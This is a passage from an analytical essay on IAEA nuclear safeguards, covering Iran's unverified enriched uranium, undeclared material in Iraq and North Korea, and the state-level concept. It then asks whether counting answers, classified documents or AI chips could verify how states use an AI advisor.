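The Agency's estimate of 440.9 kg for Iran's most highly enriched uranium dates from that day, and it was still using that figure in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If the whole stock was enriched to 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 SQs.

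The Agency can no longer establish the size, composition or location of this stock, though much of the uranium may still be underground in its original containers. Inspectors would normally check the seals and, if any were broken, measure the contents again, but they have no access to the bombed sites.

Iran and the Agency agreed on a process for resuming safeguards at those sites. But in November 2025 the Board passed another resolution, urging Iran to give information about its enriched uranium, and Iran formally cancelled the agreement in response (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. In a confidential report that June, the Agency described itself as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities", according to the Associated Press (*IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*,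 2026). The Board adopted a further resolution the same month, recalling its finding of the year before (IAEA, 2026).

The inspection at Bushehr in September 2026 provided no information about the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, because the reactor there was using Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent.

By the Agency's next report, on 13 November, the stock had gone unverified for 17 months, against a detection goal of one month. The Agency wrote that it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant that inspectors had never seen. Reuters reported that the Agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel complex that the attackers had targeted. Because inspectors have never verified an inventory there, the Agency has no earlier measurement to rely on. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France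 and Germany demanded that Iran restore access, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

### Whether Iran has a good excuse

Iran says it will fully implement safeguards again when legal and practical conditions allow. It told the Agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, particularly on nuclear sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed the need for confidentiality.

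Inspectors would have to know where Iran's uranium is to verify it, and the same information would help someone plan an air strike. Iran's agreement requires the Agency to protect confidential information, but the Agency also reports to its member states, which include the countries that bombed Iran. Two news agencies saw its confidential November report on the day it went out.

The agreement allows longer limits on access when unusual circumstances require them, but the state and the Agency must then promptly arrange another way for the Agency to do its job. Carlson cites a major safety problem, for example, as a reasonable ground for delay, and notes that no state had invoked the provision by 2022. He would count a delay as refusal only if the state made no good-faith effort to find an alternative. A bombed tunnel is surely an unusual circumstance, but Iran has cancelled the one arrangement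 it had made and now wants the threats to stop before it will discuss another. The Agency has asked it to consider "technical and gradual measures". Iran could, for example, admit inspectors to one damaged site at a time. Its fear of attack is a good reason to negotiate over how inspectors handle information about the uranium's location, but not to refuse any discussion of access.

Under paragraph 19, the Board could act on Iran's failure to account for the uranium, once it had considered Iran's reasons and given Iran a fair chance to reassure it. The Board would not have to decide whether Iran has secretly moved the uranium to a weapons workshop.

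### What the Agency knows and what governments infer

The Agency's November report called the lack of information and access a proliferation concern that Iran needed to put right "with the utmost urgency", but it did not report that Iran had diverted the uranium. Grossi said in March 2026 that the Agency believed a significant amount of it was in the tunnels at Isfahan. In July he told Sputnik that the stocks were still thought to be at Iran's nuclear facilities (*IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2026). He may well be right, but inspectors still need to count the containers.

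Grossi has also separated the state of the accounts from the question of a weapons programme. In a CNN interview a few days after the bombing began in June 2025, he said the Agency had no proof of a systematic effort by Iran to build a nuclear weapon. The Board had found Iran in non-compliance less than a week earlier, but this was consistent with his statement because the Board's complaint was that Iran had failed to cooperate and explain. The lack of proof does not show that Iran had no weapons programme, since inspectors had not received the answers or access they wanted.

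Governments did judge what Iran's uranium was for, and they disagreed. Israel justified its attack by claiming that Iran was close to having a bomb. Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, had told the Senate in March 2025 that the intelligence agencies did not think Iran was building one. President Trump said in June that she was wrong. They could all have accepted the same figure for how much uranium Iran had and still disagreed.

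Moshe Edri, the head of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, described the 440 kg as "equivalent to more than 10 nuclear devices", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran has several tons of nuclear material outside IAEA's scope*. His figure is close to the number of SQs, so it is a fair rough measure of the material. But having ten SQs is not the same as having ten bombs, and Iran's government would still have to decide to build any.

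## Undeclared material and the return of judgment

Inspectors know how much uranium to look for in Iran because Iran declared it. A government that wanted a secret weapons programme could leave material off its declaration, and accountancy would not reveal the omission. Suppose a state imports ten tonnes of natural uranium, one significant quantity (SQ), and never reports it. The uranium is missing from the opening inventory, the receipts and the closing inventory, so it does not affect the material unaccounted for (MUF), and inspectors could check every drum on the state's list and find each one full.

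### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had a comprehensive agreement and passed its inspections throughout the 1980s. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear weapons programme, with material and plants that Iraq had never declared. Carlson, in a paper for the Belfer Center, explains that the Agency had expected any secret programme to have links to the declared one, so that checks on declared material would expose it, but Iraq's had no obvious links. The agreement had always covered undeclared material too, but *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) finds that until 1991 the Agency lacked sufficient means to check whether a declaration was complete.

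North Korea's agreement took effect in 1992. The government declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams, roughly a ninetieth of an SQ. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the dust on the equipment.

Laboratories can estimate when a sample of plutonium was last purified. Reprocessing removes americium from the plutonium, and new americium then builds up as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. Nearly 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 turns into americium in the first year, and about 13 per cent in three years. The North Korean samples gave several dates, so the plant had separated plutonium more than once. The plutonium also did not match the waste. The Agency inferred that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, but it could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

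To find out, the Agency asked for a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Carlson does not count this as a failure of safeguards, since inspections had barely begun when they exposed the false declaration. The inspections succeeded because the undeclared plutonium had passed through a plant that inspectors could enter, whereas Iraq had kept its secret work away from the material they were checking.

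### Checking that a declaration is complete

A declaration is correct if every entry is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors can test correctness by checking a sample of the entries, but they have no list of what a state has left out. In 1993 the Board of Governors nevertheless decided that the Agency had to verify both correctness and completeness for North Korea, and in 1995 it extended this aim to every state with a comprehensive agreement.

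The Agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, worked out how to do this in Programme 93+2, which began in 1993. Some of the new methods, including environmental sampling, needed no new legal authority. In environmental sampling, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and a laboratory analyses the particles that stick to it. Analysts then check whether the particles fit the processes the state has declared. If they find a speck of highly enriched uranium in a plant declared to enrich only to reactor grade, it needs an explanation. They first rule out a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or contamination from elsewhere.

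Particles show that material was present, but not always how it got there. In 2003 inspectors found traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran, which had not declared making any. Iran said the traces had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad, and the Agency later found that the evidence largely supported this. Without the sampling, Iran might never have had to explain where its centrifuges came from.

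Other methods did need new authority, and in 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol to provide it. Besides its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol reports its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its manufacture and export of certain equipment, its nuclear plans for the next ten years, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors also get "complementary access" to places beyond the strategic points of ordinary inspection, usually at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. Article 4 bars the Agency from verifying this extra information mechanistically or systematically, so someone has to choose which buildings to visit.

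The protocol is voluntary. By June 2025 it was in force in 144 states, according to the IAEA. Brazil and Egypt have argued that they need not accept it until the nuclear-weapon states disarm. Carlson finds it notable that none of the non-compliance cases involved a state with a protocol. The protocol may deter cheating, but a government with something to hide also has a good reason not to sign.

### The broader conclusion

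If a state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the state remained in peaceful activities. It first drew this conclusion in 1999. For 2024, it reported drawing the conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both in force.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) describes the procedure. A group of specialists evaluates each state by looking for inconsistencies among the state's reports, the inspectors' results, and outside sources such as scientific papers and satellite images. For example, they may compare a state's declared depleted uranium with a database of radiotherapy centres, because some medical equipment uses depleted uranium as shielding. If a satellite image shows a building that is missing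 from the state's site map, the Agency asks about it. A committee then reviews the group's report and makes a recommendation to the Director General.

The Agency can draw the conclusion when it has done enough work and has found no indication that "in its judgement" would be a safeguards concern. Specialists decide whether they have looked hard enough and whether the oddities they found matter. They cannot calculate the answer as they would a material balance, which gives a number with a margin of error that another inspector can recalculate.

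According to Bytchkov and Carlson, this reasoning assumes that a state that breaks its agreement will leave signs, either physical or in published information, and that inspectors should be able to detect them. If inspectors detect none, the Agency may conclude that the state is complying, but the reliability of that conclusion depends on how good the search was.

Its strength also depends on what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state has a secret programme, and a search would find signs of such a programme half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the analyst had started at 1 per cent, it would fall to about 0.5 per cent. The remaining doubt is about ten times greater in the first case, entirely because of what the analyst believed before the search.

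The figure of "half the time" is also a guess. Inspectors can calculate their chance of finding the four empty containers in a store of 100, but nobody knows how many places in a country might hide a small enrichment plant. So in its 2014 document, the Agency expresses the targets for declared plants as probabilities of detection within a certain time, but for undeclared material it promises only to specify the level of effort "in more general terms".

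Carlson argues that the broader conclusion goes beyond what the Agency directly knows. He suggests that the Agency could better defend a report saying only that it had found no indication of undeclared material. He is right about what the evidence supports. Governments probably want to hear the stronger wording, but it hides the difference between a state that inspectors have searched thoroughly and one where they merely found nothing.

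The IAEA can also withhold its assurance without accusing anyone. Shortly before the war of June 2025, it said it could not provide assurance that Iran's programme was "exclusively peaceful" until Iran helped resolve the outstanding issues. Iran therefore had to dispel the doubt, although no government can fully prove that it is hiding nothing.

### Planning for the state as a whole

The older Safeguards Criteria prescribed the same inspections for similar plants everywhere. Since 2004 the Agency has used the term "state-level concept" for planning safeguards around a state's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. If the Agency has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it can inspect some of the state's declared plants less often, because a government with no secret reprocessing plant would struggle to use diverted spent fuel.

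Planning starts with acquisition path analysis, which sets out the technically plausible ways a state could obtain one SQ of weapons-usable metal. The 2014 document gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state could divert uranium from the plant, secretly make it into targets, irradiate the targets in the reactor and extract the plutonium at a hidden site. The Agency sets an objective for detecting each of these four steps. If inspectors had an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting each step, they would have a 59 per cent chance of detecting at least one. In practice, they can estimate these chances much better for the declared plant and reactor than for the hidden sites.

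The IAEA glossary says that path analysis "does not involve judgements about a State's intention to pursue any such path". This is accurate, but path analysis does require some expert judgment about a state's ability. The old Criteria were based on the assumption that every state might be both willing and able to make a weapon. Path analysis keeps the assumption about willingness but estimates ability separately for each state.

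The Agency then adjusts its plan using six state-specific factors:

| Factor | Examples of what the Agency considers |
|---|---|
| Type of agreement and current conclusion | Whether the state has an Additional Protocol and the broader conclusion |
| Nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities | Types of plant; ability to build enrichment equipment |
| Technical capabilities of the national accounting system | Whether its measurements meet international standards |
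| Agency's ability to use certain measures | Whether the state allows remote transmission of data |
| Nature and scope of cooperation | Late reports, refused visas, delays in giving access |
| Agency's experience in the state | Power cuts that affect cameras; unresolved anomalies |

An official could look up most of the examples. But someone has to decide how many extra inspections a late report should lead to, and the list of factors doesn't determine that number.

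### The objections of 2012–14

Governments began to question the concept openly in 2012. The Carnegie Endowment (2014) reports that they asked which states the concept would apply to, whether the Agency could manage and vet all the data, and whether its investigation of Iran was a trial run for methods it meant to use routinely elsewhere. Russia in particular asked whether information from third parties would make safeguards biased and subjective.

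In September 2012 the General Conference, in which all member states sit, asked for an explanation. In a report of August 2013, the Director General assured governments that path analysis made no judgments about intention and that the six factors excluded political considerations. Governments were not satisfied, and after six technical meetings the Secretariat issued the longer document of August 2014.

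Russia set out its remaining objections that October. Berdennikov (2014), in *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, praised the old system because inspections depended on the amount and type of material and the type of plant, regardless of the state's politics. He warned that tailored plans could be used to pressure some countries and reward others for their loyalty.

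He argued that the factors of cooperation and past experience were subjective because they depended on the Secretariat's opinion, and that "related technical capabilities" was so vague that almost anything could count. The Secretariat replied that the list of six factors was exhaustive and rested on facts. Both sides have a point, since people can agree on the date a report arrived and still disagree about how much that date matters.

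The Secretariat also promised not to shift effort from one group of states to another, and to use uniform procedures for all states with the same type of agreement. Uniform procedures provide a different kind of equality from the one Japan and West Germany sought in 1970. Two countries with identical reactors can go through the same procedure and still get different numbers of inspections. This may be a sensible use of inspectors, but a government that gets more inspections will want an explanation.

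It may have trouble finding out. National regulators and plant operators could read the old Criteria to see what inspectors were supposed to do. The Agency does not share the state-level plans, according to Bytchkov and Carlson, and some states see this as a lack of transparency. Inspectors have a good reason to keep some details to themselves, since a state could use a full plan to avoid detection. But a government can't check that the Agency has applied the six factors fairly if it can't see how they affected the plan.

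Berdennikov was most concerned about intelligence. Governments can make false allegations, and their intelligence services might use the Agency to check their own reports. He wanted the Secretariat to disclose where any outside information it used came from and to defend that information openly before the Board. The Secretariat answered that third parties supplied a very small part of its information. For comparison, states' own accounting reports contain about 700,000 entries a year. The Secretariat also said that it validated everything before use, had found some outside information not credible, and always approached the state concerned first.

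The small share is not very reassuring, because one document can start an investigation that 700,000 routine entries would not. Carlson makes a better argument for using intelligence, which is that it has helped expose every case of non-compliance so far. If a report names a place, inspectors can go there and check the claim, and an innocent state gains by letting them in. He accepts that mistakes can be disastrous, citing the wrong conclusions about Iraq's weapons that led to war in 2003. Berdennikov's rule would protect states from secret accusations, but many intelligence services would stop sharing what they knew if the Agency had to name its source.

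The Secretariat has used the 2014 method for every new state-level plan since then, but Russia still objects. *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, delivered at the treaty's 2026 review conference, called the plans "merely an experiment" until the Board had received a full report and decided on it.

### How much detection deters a state

Even if the Secretariat never writes a word about a government's intentions, they affect how much inspection is enough. Suppose a government expects to gain g from a diversion that nobody detects, and to lose b if inspectors catch it. If the probability of detection is p, its expected return from diverting is

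(1 − p)g − pb

Diversion doesn't pay if this is negative, which happens when

p > g/(g + b)

If the government would gain as much from success as it would lose from discovery, g equals b and the threshold is b/2b, or 50 per cent. If it would gain nine times as much as it would lose, the threshold is 9b/10b, or 90 per cent. A 20 per cent chance of detection, the lowest of the Agency's three usual levels, deters only governments that would lose more than four times as much from discovery as they would gain from success.

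Inspectors can raise p, but g and b depend on what a government wants and fears. A country that expects an invasion may value a bomb far more than a secure neighbour with the same reactors. Setting the right detection level for each country would therefore mean estimating how much its government wants a weapon, which is the judgment about purpose that material accountancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

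The Agency can avoid guessing which governments are tempted by using fixed detection levels, but this takes more checks. Suppose ten states each have a store of 100 containers, with 2 kg of plutonium in each container. A 90 per cent chance of detecting the loss of one SQ takes 44 checks per store, or 440 in all. If the Agency knew that only one government was strongly tempted, it could make 44 checks there and six at each of the others, where a 20 per cent chance would be enough. That comes to 98 checks instead of 440. But if it picked the wrong government, the tempted one would face a 20 per cent chance of detection instead of 90.

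The state-level concept saves some of this effort by concentrating on what each state is technically able to do, without openly estimating g and b. But technical ability is a poor guide to what a state wants, and considering how well a state cooperates may indirectly bring in some suspicion. A government that keeps delaying inspectors may be badly organised, but it may also be hiding something, and the Agency would be foolish to ignore that possibility.

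The formula is a simplification. A government acts on its own estimate of the chance of detection, which may be wrong, and the Agency's glossary calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". The loss b also depends on other governments. If they punish only half the violations that inspectors detect, the expected loss halves, and the threshold in the first example rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Carlson complains that the Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until 2005, more than three years after the breach became obvious. Better inspection cannot fully make up for such delays.

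### Weapons research without nuclear material

To make a bomb, a state has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, design the device and test the parts. It can do much of the design and testing on computers or with ordinary metals and explosives, which leaves inspectors no nuclear material to weigh and no particles to collect. A question to an AI advisor would also leave no such physical evidence.

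Iran is the main example. In November 2011 the Agency reported evidence that Iran had worked on detonators, explosives experiments, computer models and fitting a nuclear payload to a missile. In its final assessment, in December 2015, the Agency concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort at such work before the end of 2003 and had done some more afterwards, but had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and acquiring certain skills. It found no credible sign of such work after 2009, and none that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with it.

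The Agency had therefore judged what the research was for, although no declared material was missing. Many of the activities had other possible uses. Iran said, for instance, that its detonators were for civilian and conventional military purposes. The case therefore depended on how the activities fitted together. Much of the evidence came from documents supplied by several governments. The Agency compared these with its own inspection results and with records of what Iran had bought, and judged them generally consistent and credible, but Iran maintained that hostile states had fabricated them. Rival governments could not settle that dispute the way rival laboratories can settle one over plutonium, by analysing the same sample.

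Lawyers and governments also dispute whether the Agency may investigate such work. On the narrow view, it may do so only where the work has some connection, or "nexus", to nuclear material, because its agreements exist to verify that nobody diverts that material. The Additional Protocol does not clearly extend this authority, since it requires states to report research on the fuel cycle, not on weapon design. Russia has questioned the Agency's authority in this area. Berdennikov welcomed the Secretariat's assurance that path analysis would concentrate on nuclear material, partly because inspectors who studied weapon design might inadvertently help to spread it.

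Carlson replies that any weapons programme must involve nuclear material at some stage. Research on a weapon may therefore indicate that a state has undeclared material or plans to misuse what it has declared, and an agency that waited for the material to move would give little warning. This is a convincing reason to ask questions but a weaker basis for unlimited inspection, because almost any advanced work on explosives could then justify a visit. Carlson thinks the practical limit matters more than the legal one. Some of this research is so hard to detect that the Agency will usually have no leads to follow, and in most cases it could not give credible assurance that none is taking place.

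The 2015 agreement with Iran partly addressed the problem by listing activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive, including certain kinds of computer modelling and explosives work. With such a list, inspectors can check whether a listed activity took place without having to judge what the research was for. But some of the listed equipment had legitimate uses, so the agreement let Iran seek approval to use it for non-nuclear purposes, and the officials considering a request would have had to judge whether the stated purpose was believable.

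## What must be true of a thing before counting it can replace judging its use

The IAEA can account for a state's uranium but not for its research on detonators, although a bomb needs both. Uranium and plutonium happen to have properties that make counting them informative. The table lists seven of these properties and, for each, the step of safeguards that would fail without it.

| What is true of nuclear material | What would fail otherwise |
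|---|---|
| Nobody can make a nuclear weapon without it | Inspectors who found all of it could not conclude that nobody had used it in a bomb, since a bomb might contain something else |
| It is conserved, apart from changes that operators can calculate | The material balance would not close, so a gap would not point to a loss |
| Nobody can copy it | Finding it in a store would not show that it was absent from a weapons workshop |
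| Instruments can identify it | Inspectors would have to trust the labels on the containers |
| A small amount matters little | Every measurement error could hide a bomb |
| Turning it into a weapon takes time | Inspectors would discover a loss too late for anyone to respond |
| Few plants can make it | Inspectors would not know where to measure, or where to look for a secret supply |

### A material that every bomb needs

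The consultants who planned international control of atomic energy in 1946 relied on uranium being the only reasonably abundant natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* warned that protection would be "vastly more difficult" if atomic energy could come from clay, iron or some other common material. Thorium could not start a chain reaction, but a state that already had enough uranium could use thorium to make more bomb material, so the consultants wanted to control both. They expected rapid discoveries in the field but thought a system based on these two elements would stay valid for at least a decade or two, and eighty years later every nuclear weapon still depends on uranium.

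*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divides building a bomb into obtaining the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 from it, and making the weapon. A government must complete all three steps, so inspectors who can account for the material do not also have to find the weapons workshop.

Whether an advisor's answers meet this condition depends on what the states have banned. If they have banned only military use of the advisor, every violation involves at least one answer by definition. If they want to prevent a particular military project, such as a new missile, the condition probably fails, because a government could turn to its own engineers, published research or another AI. Even a complete record of the advisor's answers would then not rule out the project. Projects that only a superhuman advisor could solve would be exceptions, but they would be hard to identify in advance.

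### Conservation and copying

If a state takes four of the 100 containers in a plutonium store, random checks can expose the theft. If the store instead holds 100 answers from the advisor and the state passes copies of four to its army, all 100 remain, and inspectors could check every one and find nothing wrong.

Plutonium is conserved, so whatever the army gets is missing from the store, but an army officer can read an answer that a health official asked for and the official will still have it. Someone may also combine two answers to work out a third that the advisor never gave, so a state's stock of answers can grow without any entry in the books.

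A further problem is that answers from an AI advisor can be copied. A kilogram of plutonium in a sealed drum cannot also be in a bomb, so sealing the drum and pointing a camera at it is worthwhile. Inspectors can also catch a state showing them the same drum at two plants by visiting both at the same time, but a state could show them the same answer in both places at once.

For matter, being conserved and being impossible to copy are almost the same property. Software can partly imitate this property for information. For example, a library can lend each electronic copy of a book it has bought to only one reader at a time, so that it never has more loans than copies, but readers still remember what they read after returning the book.

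### Identifying an answer

Inspectors can recognise plutonium by its radiation, but an AI advisor's answer has no physical signature. The same advice might be on a printed page, in an encrypted file that looks like random data, or in an engineer's memory. Someone could translate or rephrase it without losing anything useful, so a search for the original wording would miss it. An inspector could perhaps recognise the advice by reading a ministry's papers, but would then be interpreting documents instead of counting. Even if the inspector read them correctly, they might not show whether the ministry wanted the advice for clinics or for troops.

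### Amounts, delays and sources

Counting nuclear material depends most on the fact that the material can't be copied. If a state could copy plutonium, it could build a bomb from the copy and an inventory would show nothing missing. The other properties, that small amounts are harmless, that a bomb takes time to make and that there are few plants, mainly affect how much inspection costs and whether its warnings are useful. For example, if a state could turn plutonium into a bomb within an hour, an inventory would still show that some was missing, but too late to help.

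Inspectors can use the significant quantity to set a threshold because one kilogram of plutonium is about as useful as another, and a few grams are no use to a bomb-maker. An AI advisor's answers are not interchangeable in this way, since a thousand about refrigerating vaccines may matter less than one about defeating an air-defence radar.

If one forbidden answer can be enough, a checker sampling at random has to read most of the answers to have a good chance of finding it. In a store of 100 containers, a 90 per cent chance of detection takes 44 checks if the state has to falsify four containers, but 90 if it has to falsify only one. For the same chance with a million answers, a checker would have to read 900,000 and be able to recognise the forbidden one from reading it. A large project might need thousands of answers, which would make it easier to detect, but the checker would have to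 estimate the number separately for each kind of project.

The time between getting an answer and using it varies just as widely. A government might need years to build a jet engine from an advisor's design but could follow advice on where to send troops the same afternoon, so no single inspection timetable would suit both. Early discovery is also less useful for answers than for plutonium. Governments can demand that a state return missing plutonium, and inspectors can check that it has, but an officer who has read an answer still knows it after returning the page.

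Inspectors know roughly where to look for nuclear material. Uranium is widespread, but rich deposits form only under special geological conditions, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* adds that bombs take a vast scientific and industrial effort. Of the seven conditions, an advisor comes closest to meeting this one. If there is only one advisor, all its answers come from the data centres that run it, and a checker could know where those are, although any telephone can store an answer once it has been sent.

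### Counting secret documents

The United States has tried to account for information much as inspectors account for fuel assemblies. Its weapons laboratories numbered their secret documents, recorded where each one was and took inventories. *Accountability for Livermore's Secret Classified Documents Is Inadequate* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, describes the results at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which held about 600,000 such documents.

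In May 1990, officials from the Department of Energy, which owns the laboratory, checked about 1,200 of the documents and found none missing. The next month the laboratory reported that it had done a complete count and found more than 12,000 documents, or 2 per cent, missing. A random sample of 1,200 should have included about 24 of these, but the officials had not sampled at random. They had checked all ten documents held by one group and only 30 of the more than 16,000 held by another, and most of the missing documents belonged to the larger groups.

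By January 1991 staff had accounted for about 2,000 of the missing documents. Officials blamed poor record-keeping for the rest, and the auditors did find a custodian who had mistyped several document numbers. But the laboratory had not assessed whether the secrets in the missing documents had got out. Even finding every document would not have shown whether they had, because a spy can photograph a document and put it back.

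The Joint Security Commission, a panel that reviewed American security rules, recommended in 1994 that the government stop tracking and counting classified documents. The panel argued in *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security* that counting 100 documents in the morning and 100 in the evening has no value if somebody can copy them electronically at midday and send them out. Some senior officials knew of no case in which document accounting had exposed a spy. The panel also heard that when documents went missing, long inquiries invariably concluded that someone had destroyed them by accident.

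Counting also took a lot of work. One large contractor estimated that each classified document took 98 minutes of handling a year. At that rate, Livermore's collection would have needed 980,000 hours a year, the work of nearly 500 full-time staff. The estimate may be high, since contractors wanted the rule dropped.

The Department of Energy had already relaxed its own accounting rules for Secret documents in 1991 and 1992, and for Top Secret ones in 1998. Then the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico lost track of hard drives that held some of the department's most sensitive information. Staff noticed only because a fire led to an unscheduled check. The Department of Energy's *Control of Classified Weapons Data at the National Weapons Laboratories* (2000) reports that, without the accounts, the laboratories could no longer tell whether a document was missing, who was responsible for it or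 who had last had it. In 1999, the directors of all three weapons laboratories had asked for the accounts to be restored.

Their request is a good reason not to dismiss document accounting altogether. A record of who held what can narrow the search for a leak, and people who have signed for a document are likely to be more careful with it. But the department's review accepted that an employee with authorised access could still copy a document or tell someone what was in it. Under the rules, a disk also counted as a single document, although it could hold as much information as thousands. The number of items therefore gave little idea of how much information the laboratories had, let alone how much had leaked.

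### The missing disks at Los Alamos

Los Alamos set out to build a better system for tracking its disks and other removable media, mainly to identify where each item was and who was responsible for it. Several of the project's staff came from the laboratory's nuclear safeguards groups. *Sixty Percent Conceptual Design Report* (Gardiner, Graton and colleagues, 2003) proposed starting with bar codes and adding radio tags and detectors at vault exits. Even a flawless system would not have recorded what was on a disk or whether anyone had copied it.

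Los Alamos had not yet solved its tracking problems when staff reported two classified disks missing on 7 July 2004. A week later a laser partially blinded a student, and on 16 July the director suspended all but critical work. According to GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), almost all office work resumed within about a month, but most work involving classified disks or other serious hazards resumed only between October and the following February. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million and its federal overseers put the upper limit at $370 million, but GAO considered neither figure accurate. The suspension also cancelled a training course for IAEA inspectors, some of whom went into the field without it.

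Investigators later concluded that the two disks had never existed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for them, and the employees responsible then falsified the records to hide the mistake. A separate FBI investigation supported this conclusion, according to CBS News. The Energy Department cut the University of California's fee for running the laboratory from a possible $8.7 million to $2.9 million.

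Nuclear accounts contain clerical errors too, and a false entry for a drum of plutonium would also send inspectors looking for a drum that did not exist. But they could check whether the plant had ever received enough plutonium to fill it. Copying files onto a disk removes nothing from the computer, so investigators at Los Alamos could not check for a matching loss.

Los Alamos also had no threshold below which it could ignore a loss, whereas nuclear inspectors can compare a shortfall with the significant quantity. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Internal Controls over Accountable Classified Removable Electronic Media* (2009) warns that losing even one piece of such media can seriously harm national security. Los Alamos therefore had to take the disks seriously, although safety problems were also a large part of the reason it stopped work.

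In later incidents, the items missing from the count were again probably not the ones that leaked. GAO reported that Los Alamos could not account for nine disks and similar items, which the department thought somebody had probably destroyed. In another case, a subcontractor with a security clearance took classified information home on a memory stick and in documents, and law enforcement officers found it when they searched the house.

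The laboratories counted the objects that held secrets, such as pages and disks, but someone could take the secrets without any object going missing. A register of an advisor's answers would have the same weakness.

### Counting something other than the answers

The case against counting answers can be put as a short argument:

1. Counting a thing can replace judging its use only if a forbidden use would change what inspectors find.
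2. A forbidden use changes what they find only if it removes the thing from where it should be, or if they can detect the thing where it should not be.
3. A state that misuses an answer can keep the original in place, and no instrument can find the copy.
4. Therefore, counting answers cannot replace judging their use.

The argument relies only on the facts about conservation, copying and identification, so it would hold even if every answer took a year to exploit. The states could try to make the third premise false by letting officials read answers only in a guarded room, without taking notes, but the officials would still remember what they had read.

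A defender of counting can accept all of this and reply that the answers are the wrong thing to count. The IAEA counts a power reactor's fuel, not the uses of its electricity. Accountancy needs only something countable that every forbidden use requires. For an advisor, that could be the chips it runs on, since a state can't copy them the way it can copy an answer.

Research on AI treaties gives this reply some support. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that outsiders can detect, restrict and measure compute in ways that are not possible for data, algorithms or trained models, and likens a registry of advanced chips to nuclear material accountancy. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying compliance with rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than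 problems nuclear arms control has already overcome. But rules on how developers train a system differ from rules on what people may ask it afterwards.

Logged exchanges could also be counted. The advisor's operator could record every question and answer before the answer left the data centre, and keep the log where the asker could not alter it. Information is easier to guard at a few central points than to trace after it has left. Los Alamos moved in a similar direction with its disks. Its 2003 design report suggested giving staff screens and keyboards without removable media. After the suspension, the laboratory destroyed about 15,000 items and moved the other 20,000 into 20 central vaults.

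This reply shows that something other than an advisor's answers, such as the machine or the log, might be worth counting, but it does not justify counting the answers themselves. The machine or the log would still have to satisfy the first premise. Forbidden and permitted questions both pass through the machine and leave the chips in place. By contrast, a state that wants to put civilian plutonium in a bomb has to take it out of storage. Counting would work as well on an advisor only if misuse left a comparable difference, such as computation that nobody can explain or more questions than the declared civilian work requires.

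## Counting chips, computation and capability

An official can copy an AI advisor's answer in a second, so a checker may not be able to track the answers. The checker might instead count the chips the advisor runs on, add up the computation they do, or measure the model's ability. An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, and a large advisor would run on thousands of them. Chips are much harder to copy than answers because making them takes a semiconductor factory.

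### How chips compare with nuclear material

In some ways chips are easier to account for than plutonium. Chips are separate items that inspectors can count without measurement error, whereas some plutonium sticks to the pipes of the plants that process it. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. American export controls already cover both the chips and the machines, as Ansari notes. But Ansari warns that production won't stay this concentrated indefinitely, and that the time left to build controls around it is shrinking.

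Chips are harder to recognise than plutonium because a chip in a crate emits no radiation. An inspector has to identify it by a serial number or by a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it. Working chips draw power and give off heat, so a large data centre in operation is much easier to notice than a warehouse of unused chips.

Each generation of chips also performs more operations per second than the last, while a kilogram of plutonium is as useful for a bomb today as it was in 1970. A register would therefore have to record how many operations per second a site can perform, much as inspectors count the uranium-235 in low enriched fuel rather than the fuel's total weight. Even then, a fixed threshold would soon be out of date. According to Ansari, the computation used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, growing 350 million-fold in 13 years.

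The most serious difference is that the same chips can do almost any kind of computing without leaving the building. A data centre can forecast the weather, answer a general's question and simulate a drug on the same day, and inspectors will still find every chip in its rack. A complete count of chips gives an upper limit on how much computing a state can do, but inspectors have to measure the computing itself to find out how much it has done.

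### The proposed checks

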